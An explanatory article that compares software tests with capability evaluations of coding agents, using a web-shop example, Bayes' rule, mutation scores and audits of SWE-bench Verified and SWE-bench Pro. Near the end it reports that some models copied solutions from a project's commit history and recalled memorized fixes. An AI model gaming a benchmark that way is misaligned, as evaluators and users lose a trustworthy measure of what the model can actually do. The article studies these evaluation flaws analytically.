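# Integration and regression tests as checks on AI-written code, compared with capability evaluations

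## What do software tests and capability evaluations each measure?

A software test is a short piece of code that runs another piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. A capability evaluation is a set of sample tasks that researchers or companies give to an AI model to estimate how much it can do. Automated testing by programmers spread through the software industry in the early 2000s, long before evaluations of coding models appeared. Now that language models write code, both are relevant to deciding whether to accept a particular change that a model has made to a program.

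One small program is enough to define most of the terms. Imagine a web shop. A discount function takes 10% off any basket worth $100 or more. A payment service, which an outside company runs, charges the customer's card. An order database keeps a record of what each customer bought, and some checkout code calls the other parts in turn. The discount function is four lines of Python:

```
def discount(total):
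    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

### Tests of one function, of several parts, and of the whole shop

A unit test automatically checks one function or component in isolation. For an online shop, it might call `discount(200)` and check that the answer is 180. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, gives the example of a calculator test that subtracts 5 from 2 and checks for −3. An integration test checks that several components work together. It might run the shop's checkout code against a real database and then check that the order was saved at the discounted price. An end-to-end test checks a whole user task by opening the shop in a browser, filling a basket, paying, and waiting for the confirmation page.

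Bender's very rough guideline is 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests. Unit tests are fast and stable, and when one fails the programmer has only a few lines to search. They cannot verify how two components interact, so integration and end-to-end tests are needed for that.

Nobody wants to charge a real card every time the tests run. Trenk and Bly, in *Test Doubles*, another chapter of the Google book, work through almost exactly this case. They replace the payment service with a stand-in that returns "true" whenever the shop tries to charge a card. Even something this crude lets a test check that the shop refuses an expired card, because that path through the code never reaches the service. Programmers commonly call such stand-ins mocks. (Trenk and Bly prefer "test double" for the whole family and keep "mock" for a stand-in whose behavior the test itself specifies,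 but the looser usage is widespread.)

A mock sacrifices fidelity, the closeness of its behavior to that of the real component. A payment mock that always returns "true" cannot show what the shop does when the real service times out. Graves adds in *Larger Testing* that the engineer who writes a mock usually did not write the real component and may misunderstand it. If the real component later changes but the mock does not, the unit tests keep passing.

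Every test also needs something to compare the result with. This is the test oracle: whatever tells a test what the right result is. In the first unit test above, it is the number 180. A definition from Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, makes its role exact. Let $p$ be the correct program, $f$ a faulty version of it and $t$ a test. The test triggers the fault if the two versions give different outputs on the test's input. It detects the fault only if, in addition, the faulty output disagrees with the oracle:

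$$\text{detected}(f,t) \leftrightarrow \text{output}(f,t) \neq \text{output}(p,t) \;\land\; \text{output}(f,t) \neq \text{oracle}(t)$$

If a careless edit changes 0.9 to 0.1, `discount(200)` returns 20 instead of 180. A test that calls `discount(200)` and only checks that the result is positive triggers this fault but does not detect it. The right answer is easy to work out by hand in the shop example, but finding an oracle, a way to determine the correct output, is harder in larger programs.

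### Running the tests on every change

A regression is something that worked before a change but no longer works after it. To find regressions, programmers keep a regression suite, a collection of tests that passed before, and rerun it after each change. Any of the shop's tests can join the suite once it passes, including a unit test first written for a new feature.

In continuous integration, a server automatically reruns the tests on every change. Tannenbaum's *Continuous Integration* describes how Google does this. When a programmer proposes a change, the system runs the fast, reliable tests before the change joins the shared code, and runs slower and larger tests afterwards. If everything passes, the system marks the change green. Running every test up front would keep engineers waiting too long, so Google accepts that some bad changes will get in and that someone will have to roll them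 back. Even running every test up front would miss some failures, because two changes can each pass alone and still break something once both are in. Tannenbaum reports that this happens most days at Google's scale.

Bender describes the problems Google's search web server had in 2005. At one point, engineers had to roll back more than 80% of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The team's lead then required tests with every code change and had them run continuously. Within a year, the number of emergency releases fell by half. This is a before-and-after account of one team, from the company that went on to adopt the practice everywhere, and other things may have changed that year. But a lull in activity does not explain the drop, because the project was taking in a record number of changes every quarter.

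The system depends on people trusting test failures, and flaky tests weaken that trust. The test policy of Fuchsia, Google's open-source operating system, defines a flaky test as one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on exactly the same revision of the code. Some of the shop's tests could easily be flaky. An end-to-end test that gives the payment company's server five seconds to respond will fail whenever the network is slow. A test that creates a coupon valid "today" will fail if it runs across midnight. Larger tests are more likely to be flaky than unit tests because they involve more components. Teams often rerun a flaky test when it fails, or remove it from the pre-submission checks until someone fixes it.

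### Coding agents and the evaluations that rate them

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a request by using tools to read, edit and run code over many steps. If the shop's owner requests a student discount, the agent may search the files, edit the discount function, run the tests, read the failures and try again. The model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, instructions and context. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, gives the company's Claude Code as an example. It also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, which people easily forget when they read a score.

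The term "capability evaluation" has broader and narrower meanings. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a broad definition that includes a system's unplanned and dangerous abilities. According to the paper, developers and regulators use these evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and companies use them to judge whether it can automate one of their tasks. The US standards agency NIST (2026) uses the term for automated evaluations of general abilities in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. The meaning relevant to code is close to NIST's: a set of sample tasks used to estimate how much a model or agent can do. A public set of such tasks is called a benchmark.

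In Anthropic's vocabulary, a task has defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at the task, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. For coding tasks, the grader usually runs tests. An agent may pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run several. They can then report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, which is useful when someone can discard bad attempts. If the agent needs to work every time, the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all $k$ trials succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each independent trial, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

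The headline figure is nearly always an average over tasks. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes two things that this average might estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the evaluators might have drawn a different sample of questions. Anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence about the web shop is relying on generalized accuracy, and also assuming that the shop's code resembles what the benchmark contains. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation, but recommends them as particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

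### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The best-known coding benchmark, *SWE-bench*, is a capability evaluation that relies heavily on ordinary software tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. They kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files. For each one, they ran the tests before and after applying the human programmer's fix.

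The benchmark sorts tests by their results before and after the human fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check whether a patch deals with the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check whether a patch leaves the rest of the program working. The benchmark ignores tests that fail after the fix. Jimenez and colleagues discarded candidate tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most of the checking is regression testing.

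Imagine the web shop as one of these projects. Its discount function once had `>` where `>=` now stands, and a customer complained that an order of exactly $100 got no discount. The agent receives the text of the complaint and the code as it was at the time. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts it, "The model does not see the tests." Once the agent has produced its patch, the grading runs in a fixed order:

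1. The grading program resets the code to its state before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the hidden tests, then applies the agent's patch.
3. It runs the tests and records which ones pass.
4. It counts the task as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes. A missing result counts as a failure.

Here the fail-to-pass test checks that `discount(100)` is 90. The pass-to-pass tests include checks that `discount(50)` is still 50 and that orders still reach the database. An agent that addressed the complaint by giving every customer 10% off would pass the first check, fail the check on the $50 basket, and get no credit.

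The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by software engineers, had reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores that month, partly because it had found tests that reject correct fixes. The all-or-nothing grading rule is still in use, and *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports results under it for Python and for a Java counterpart.

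### Can the agent do it, and can it still do it?

Anthropic divides evaluations of agents by purpose. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do, and it should start with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate is low and has room to improve. A regression evaluation measures whether the agent still handles the tasks it used to handle. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a fall is a sign that something has broken. Once an agent passes every task in a capability evaluation, those tasks can no longer measure improvement, but they can "graduate" to a regression evaluation and be used to detect a decline.

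A regression evaluation for the shop's agent might consist of a few dozen past requests that the agent carried out correctly, such as adding a coupon type or changing how the shop rounds prices. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks, drawn from real failures, a good start. The team would rerun them whenever it changed the agent's instructions or switched to a new model. The shop's regression suite also consists of things that used to pass, but it checks the shop's code, whoever wrote it, while the regression evaluation checks the agent. The agent may have become worse at its job even if the shop's code has not changed.

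### What the comparison turns on

SWE-bench and a project's own test suite both consist of tests, but they test different software. The benchmark's pass-to-pass tests are real regression tests, written by the maintainers of the projects it draws on. Suppose an agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified rewrites a shop's checkout code. The score means that the agent's patches passed the tests for 400 of 500 issues in other people's programs. None of those tests ran the shop's checkout code, but the shop's own suite runs it with the agent's change in place.

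Two further differences follow from this one. The benchmark produces an average, which does not identify the patches that failed, while the shop's suite shows whether one change passed and usually gives the name of any test that broke. The benchmark score also exists before the agent has written anything for the shop, so it can help the shop choose an agent but cannot show that a later edit broke the refund page. The suite can check that edit once it is written and give a result before it reaches any customer.

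A green verdict from a suite that checks very little is not worth much, however, so it helps to have some measure of the suite itself. The most familiar one is coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute. Bender warns against leaning on it, because coverage records that a line ran and nothing about whether the result was right. Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, for instance turning `==` into `!=`, and reruns the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share of these planted faults that the suite detects:

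$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{killed mutants} + \text{surviving mutants}}$$

Take a suite with two tests for the discount function, one checking that `discount(50)` is 50 and the other that `discount(200)` is 180. Between them they execute every line, so coverage is 100%. Now plant three faults, one at a time:

| Planted fault | `discount(50)` | `discount(200)` | Outcome |
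|---|---|---|---|
| `0.9` becomes `1.1` | 50, passes | 220, fails | killed |
| the last line returns `0` | 0, fails | 180, passes | killed |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 50, passes | 180, passes | survives |

The suite detects two of the three faults, a mutation score of 67%. The fault it misses is the bug the customer complained about, which affects only baskets of exactly $100. A third test, checking that `discount(100)` is 90, would catch it and raise the score to 100%.

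Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. If the tool changes the last line to `return total * 1`, no test can detect the change. Hamidi and colleagues exclude equivalent mutants from the count, as does *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). The formula in *Exploring the Combination of Test Generation and Test Amplification for Regression Testing* (2026) divides by all mutants, so adding this fourth mutant would put the two-test suite's score at 50%. Mutation scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

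A mutation score also doesn't show whether the original program is correct, because a mutant counts as killed when its output differs from that program's. If the shop's owner wanted 15% off and the programmer typed `0.9`, a suite that expects 180 for a $200 basket would pass and could still kill every mutant.

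## Why does a model's benchmark score say little about one particular change?

Suppose the owner of the web shop uses an agent that succeeds on 90% of a benchmark's tasks, and the agent has just rewritten the refund page. It is tempting to conclude that the new refund page has a 90% chance of being right. The argument against this has four premises:

1. A benchmark score is an average over a sample of tasks.
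2. The refund page comes from a codebase outside that sample, with its own dependencies and with requirements that nobody wrote down.
3. The score is the same for every change the agent makes, so it cannot separate a faulty change from a sound one.
4. A test runs the changed code itself, and its result can differ from one change to the next.

If all four hold, the score gives at most a starting estimate, and updating that estimate for the refund page requires something like a test. How much this matters depends on how widely success varies between tasks. If an agent had a 90% chance of success on every task, the average would be a good estimate for the refund page too.

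### How much success varies from task to task

Anthropic notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, express this with a formula from research on exams:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's ability, $\beta$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference $\theta - \beta$ into a probability of success. An agent with $\theta = 2.2$ succeeds 90% of the time when $\beta = 0$, 50% when $\beta = 2.2$ and 10% when $\beta = 4.4$. A benchmark score is evidence about $\theta$, but the shop's owner also needs the refund page's $\beta$, and nobody has measured it.

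Ge and colleagues tested how well results from three coding benchmarks could predict which tasks each agent would solve on a fourth, SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench and covers more varied projects. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Predicting from each model's average success rate scored 0.571. A version fitted to the SWE-bench Pro results themselves, which serves as a ceiling, scored 0.913. The average-based method gives a model the same figure for every task, so its small gain over chance came from telling strong models from weak ones, and it can't identify which tasks a given model will fail. Adding information about the tasks, such as the issue text and the state of the code, raised the score from 0.571 to as much as 0.696.

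Unwritten requirements make a benchmark score even less informative about a particular change. Perhaps the shop's bookkeeping software requires refunds to be negative amounts, and the only person who knew this has left. No benchmark task contains that fact, so an agent can be very good at fixing bugs in public Python projects and still not guess it.

An average score also doesn't show what kind of failures to expect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For example, an agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks and one that has a one in ten chance of failing each task both score 90%. Their proposed consistency measure, the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks with success rates $p$, gives the predictable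 agent 1 and the random one 0.64. Retrying helps only the random agent. A success rate also counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted production database.

### What a passing test adds

If the 90% carries over to the shop, which is a generous assumption, 900 of every 1,000 changes are correct and 100 are faulty. If the shop's suite passes every correct change and catches 80% of the faulty ones, 900 correct changes and 20 faulty ones pass. A change that passes is therefore correct with probability 900/920, or about 98%.

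This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Write $q$ for the agent's success rate, $d$ for the share of faulty changes that the suite catches, and $a$ for the share of correct changes that it wrongly rejects:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a) + (1-q)(1-d)}$$

A pass multiplies the odds that the change is right by $(1-a)/(1-d)$. For this suite the factor is 5, so the odds rise from 9:1 to 45:1.

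The difference looks small for one change, but it grows quickly over many. If the changes are independent, the chance that 20 of them are all right is the single-change probability raised to the 20th power. In the rows with a suite, every change has passed it:

| Agent's success rate | Suite | One change is right | All 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | none | 95% | 36% |
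| 90% | catches 20% of faults | 92% | 18% |
| 90% | catches 80% of faults | 98% | 64% |
| 90% | catches 80%, wrongly rejects 5% of correct changes | 98% | 63% |
| 95% | catches 80% of faults | 99% | 81% |

With the stronger suite, the 90% agent does much better than an untested agent that makes half as many mistakes, but with the weak suite it does worse. The break-even point is a suite that catches about 53% of faults, so the case for tests over a better model depends on having a fairly strong suite. The two can also be combined, and the last row shows that a better model with a good suite does better than either one alone.

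If tests wrongly reject 5% of correct changes, a pass is nearly as reliable as it would be with no false alarms, but more than a third of the rejected changes are fine, and someone has to look into them. These false alarms may do less harm than that suggests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 successive requests and deliberately told them that some correct work had failed. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of chains completed by at most 2 percentage points, because the agents' needless repairs nearly always left the code working.

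A pass raises confidence only if correct code is more likely to pass than faulty code, and tests generated by a model may not meet that condition. *CVeDRL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model of such tests to show that the condition holds when $p$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$, where $p$ is the probability that a test's expected answer is valid and $c$ is the average share of the program's branches that the tests exercise. The share of valid expected answers must therefore exceed about 55.6% at 80% coverage and about 83.3% at 20% coverage.

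### Where the assumptions give way

The 20-change figures wrongly assume that changes succeed or fail independently. Some faults cluster in hard projects. An agent that is always right on nine projects in ten and always wrong on the tenth also averages 90%, but its chance of getting 20 changes in a row right within one project is 90%, not the 12% that independence predicts. Cuadron and Gupta found strong clustering. All ten of their agents finished 16% of the chains on the first attempt and none of them finished another 16%, where independence would predict fewer than one chain. But faults also spread, and a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often. Overall, agents that completed 95% of individual requests completed 51% of chains, compared with 36% under independence. The table's exact percentages for 20 changes are therefore not forecasts, but the single-change column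 doesn't depend on independence.

The detection rate is a bigger worry because, in practice, the shop's owner would not be given a figure such as 80%. Even widely used test suites miss faults. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), the coding agent Codex examined 20,375 programs submitted as solutions to set problems and found 589 faulty ones that the official tests had accepted. Five agents together found at least 906. The shop can estimate its own suite's detection rate by planting faults, such as a flipped `>=`, but agents' real mistakes may be harder to catch.

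There is also no single rate for all changes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of that time write solutions to short Python problems. They checked the solutions with each problem's original, rather limited tests, then used a much larger set to judge which were actually correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Bayes' rule alone predicts some of this. If an agent gets 50% of changes right and the suite catches 80% of the wrong ones, only 83% of the changes that pass are right. But Stroebl and colleagues traced most of the effect to a subset of problems with poor tests. They also found that false passes became more common as a model made more attempts, because the problems still unsolved after a few tries were the hard ones. The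 64% in the table is therefore somewhat too high, since the suite would send back one or two of the 20 changes on average, and a repaired version that finally passes deserves less trust than a change that passed the first time.

A test suite's detection rate has the same weakness as the benchmark score. A rate of 80% is an average over faults, so it does not show whether the suite would catch the particular fault that might be in the refund page. The suite's advantage over the benchmark is therefore only one of degree. The shop can measure the suite's detection rate on its own code, check whether any test opens the refund page, and add one if none does. The suite's result also depends on the change being tested, whereas the agent's score is the same for every change.

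The calculation also assumes that the tests and the agent have different blind spots. If the agent misreads a requirement and then writes tests from the same misreading, the faulty code passes every time. If all of an agent's faults are of this kind, $d$ is zero and the owner is back at 90%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the general point that the joint miss rate of two correlated checkers approaches the miss rate of either one alone, rather than the product of their miss rates. *BACE* (2026), a method for generating code and tests together, therefore treats a pass as a noisy sensor reading. Faulty code may pass a valid test, correct code may happen to pass a broken test, or faulty code may pass a broken test. The 80% suite above allowed only for the first of these.

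It is less clear how to get tests with different blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same company or were both accurate. That suggests using a different company's model to write the tests. But when Sion and April (2026) tried this on three small services in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a second provider's model caught no more planted faults. Starting a fresh conversation, so that the tester had not seen the builder's reasoning, did help. Three services is a small sample, and leaderboard questions are not tests of code, so neither result settles much. An existing regression suite partly avoids the problem because its tests were written before the agent could misread the request, but for the same reason it cannot check new behavior.

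### Would a good enough model make the tests redundant?

The strongest objection to keeping the suite is that, even if all of the above is true, a pass adds less as models improve and $q$ approaches 1. At a 99.9% success rate, a pass on the 80% suite raises the probability only to 99.98%, which may not justify keeping it.

This is an old question in manufacturing. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, recounts the rule that the quality expert W. E. Deming gave in 1986: inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. For a test suite that misses some faults and raises some false alarms, the rule becomes:

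$$(1-q)\,d\,L > C + q\,a\,h$$

The left side is the expected saving from faults caught, where $L$ is the cost of a fault that escapes. The right side consists of the cost $C$ of running the suite and the expected cost of false alarms, at $h$ each.

Microsoft has used much the same sum. Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, put machine time at $0.03 a minute, looking into a failed test at $9.60, and an escaped fault at $4.20 per affected developer per hour. At those prices, a ten-minute suite with a 5% false alarm rate costs about $0.78 per change. If an escaped fault holds up ten developers for an eight-hour day, it costs $336, and the suite pays for itself until the agent is right on about 99.7% of changes. If a fault costs $10,000, the threshold is about 99.99%. If it costs $5, as it might on a hobby page, the threshold is about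 83%, and the owner of a 90% agent would do better to skip the suite. (None of this includes writing and maintaining the tests, which would lower all three thresholds.)

So the objection holds for failures that cost little, and for many individual test runs even where failures are expensive. Herzig and colleagues replayed more than 37 million past test runs from three Microsoft products, skipping a run whenever its expected cost exceeded its expected benefit. This would have removed 35% to 50% of the runs and saved up to about $2 million per product. Between 0.2% and 13.4% of defects would have escaped at least one check. But the rule could skip a test only if the same test would run on the same change later, so the result supports running tests less often but not dropping them.

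Anyone who wants to drop the tests would also need to confirm that $q$ is 99.7% on their own code. A benchmark score can't show this, for the reasons already given. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats all failure rates as equally likely and, after $n$ good items in a row, puts the chance that the next one is good at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Twenty flawless changes give about 95%. Reaching 99.7% takes about 340 in a row, each of which somebody has to check, and the count starts again when the team switches to a new model.

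## How reliable are coding benchmark scores, and what are they good for?

An agent's success rate, the $q$ in Bayes' rule, usually comes from a benchmark. But benchmark tests reject some correct fixes and accept some wrong ones, and the answers may have been in the model's training data. Audits since 2025 have found enough of these three problems that a score is hard to interpret as a success rate, even on the benchmark's own tasks. Scores are still useful for several decisions that a project's test suite cannot inform.

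### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tests. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the company kept 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

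OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation, which caused many working fixes to fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

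One of the over-strict cases comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had complained that pyreverse, a companion program that draws diagrams of classes, ignored type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The human fix put some of the new logic in a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the complaint, and the tests import that function by name. An agent could make pyreverse read type hints correctly and still fail, because without a function of that name the test file crashes before it checks any diagrams.

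A case from SymPy, a mathematics library, shows the other common flaw. The human-written change fixed three bugs in one function. The benchmark's task description mentions only one of them, but its tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them, and unfair tests are one reason for struggling. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. That would leave little room for the benchmark to show which of two good models is better.

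### Answers the models had already seen

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2".

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or solutions were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because its tasks come from public projects that many companies train on. To measure the extent of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference fix for each problem and 15 turns to get the model to reveal it. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the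 worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away.

For at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce a reference fix or exact details of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the task description and the corrected lines of code.

The exercise showed that every model tested remembered something. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but didn't estimate how much this raised their scores. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. How much of a score comes from memory matters a great deal for the web shop, because an agent can't have memorized the fix for a bug in the shop's refund page if nobody has ever fixed it.

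### The replacement lasted less than five months

SWE-bench Pro draws its tasks from the history of existing projects, much as SWE-bench does. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit came out on July 8, 2026, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a post on the company Hyrax's blog from the following day.

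An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first, agents that could run the tests and explore the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, labeling 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 broken ones (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

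Over-strict tests and unstated requirements turned up again. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions called for a single space, while the hidden test expected two. Other tasks had misleading descriptions, or tests weak enough that an incomplete fix could pass.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable as posed. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's figure could also be too low, since neither of its reviews covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

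The 80.3% score corresponds to about 587 passed tasks, but the engineers left only 482 unflagged, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks that they considered broken. They flagged about 69 tasks mainly for thin tests, which would explain some of those passes. That still leaves at least 36 passes on tasks where the tests or the description should have hindered a correct fix. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, and it can also remember the answer or look it up. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models were copying the solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes.

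### Wrong fixes that pass

Three studies have looked for the opposite error by writing extra tests and comparing how the agent's patch and the human fix behaved.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. When a patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers judged whether the original tests were inadequate. One task, from the charting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test uses data with gaps in both the x and y values. One agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only the x values had a gap.

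Yu and colleagues found 23 tasks with weak tests in Lite and 26 in Verified. Of the patches that passed those weak tests, 28.4% in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. These percentages exclude passing patches for all other tasks. The researchers also repaired the program that reads test results from the logs, because it had been misreading test names in more than half of all tasks. Correcting both problems exposed 345 wrong patches. Scores changed little. The top agent on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the agent that had been second.

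SWE-bench's grading runs only the test files that the human programmer changed along with the fix, so most of a project's regression tests may never run. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The full suites caught 68 of them (7.8%). One patch changed how Django encodes session data, the information that a website keeps about a visitor. It passed the benchmark's tests but failed a test in another file because Django's existing decoding function was apparently incompatible with the new encoding.

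The researchers then had a language model write tests that would pass on the human fix and fail on the agent's patch, or the reverse. It produced such tests for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behavior is not always an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches concerned a SymPy function that creates a point from its coordinates. With a certain setting turned off, the function raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept points that really had imaginary coordinates.

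Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. The 11% figure assumes that all the undecided patches were correct. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31%. The uncertainty comes largely from vague issue descriptions, and more tests would not remove it.

The largest of the three studies is by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, with the same lead author as UTBoost. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified and strengthened the tests in two stages:

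1. A language model wrote tests for lines of code that the human fix affected and the existing tests did not run.
2. The model wrote deliberately wrong fixes that could still pass, and then tests to catch them. This is a form of mutation testing, with plausible mistakes instead of mechanical ones.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Most of the gain in the first stage came from just asking for more tests. Aiming the tests at lines that had not run increased the number of tasks with a newly rejected patch only from 190 to 198, while the planted mistakes raised it to 251. Bender's warning about coverage seems to apply here too.

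| Study | Passing patches on SWE-bench Verified | Judged wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (UTBoost) | from 45 agents | 169 patches | leader down 1.4 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from 3 agents | about 11% | average down a little over 6 points |
| Yu and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | 11,041, from 30 agents | 19.8% | average down 14.6 points |

The studies used different patches, but the numbers probably rose mainly because each study checked more thoroughly than the last. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the SWE-ABS patches. There is no reason to think that the latest study found everything.

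But stricter tests also reject more correct patches. SWE-ABS found that its tests for 53 of the 500 tasks rejected valid alternatives to the human fix. The 19.8% figure was calculated after correcting those tests, and excluding the 53 tasks instead gives 15.2%. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the human fix converts the database password to text before passing it on, but 25 agent patches do not. The original tests tried only text passwords, while the new test tries a number. The issue asked for a different way of launching the database program, and programmers could reasonably disagree about whether handling a numeric password was part of the job.

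Because tests can accept wrong fixes and reject correct ones, an agent's true success rate is uncertain. The leading agent in the SWE-ABS study passed 394 of 500 tasks under the original tests and 311 under the stronger ones. If it also wrote correct fixes for all 82 flawed problems in OpenAI's audit, and the tests rejected every one, its real total would be 393. So if the study and the audit are both right, its true success rate could be from 62% to 79%. This range does not account for memorized answers.

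### Do a project's own tests have the same faults?

Tests are over-strict mostly because benchmarks take them out of the project they were written for. As OpenAI points out in its second audit, programmers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, often after a long discussion. Pylint's tests could reasonably import `get_annotation`, because the function was part of the change they were checking. They became unfair only when the benchmark used them to grade someone who had seen neither the function nor the tests.

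The web shop's agent, by contrast, can run the existing tests, read the import error and supply the missing function, or the owner can decide that the test is wrong and change it. False alarms still take up time in an ordinary project, but someone can investigate them, whereas in a benchmark they just lower the score.

Contamination hardly matters to the shop either. If an agent remembers a solution from a public project and that solution passes a thorough set of the shop's own tests, the owner has working code. Remembered solutions are a problem for a benchmark because its scores are used to predict how the agent will do on something new.

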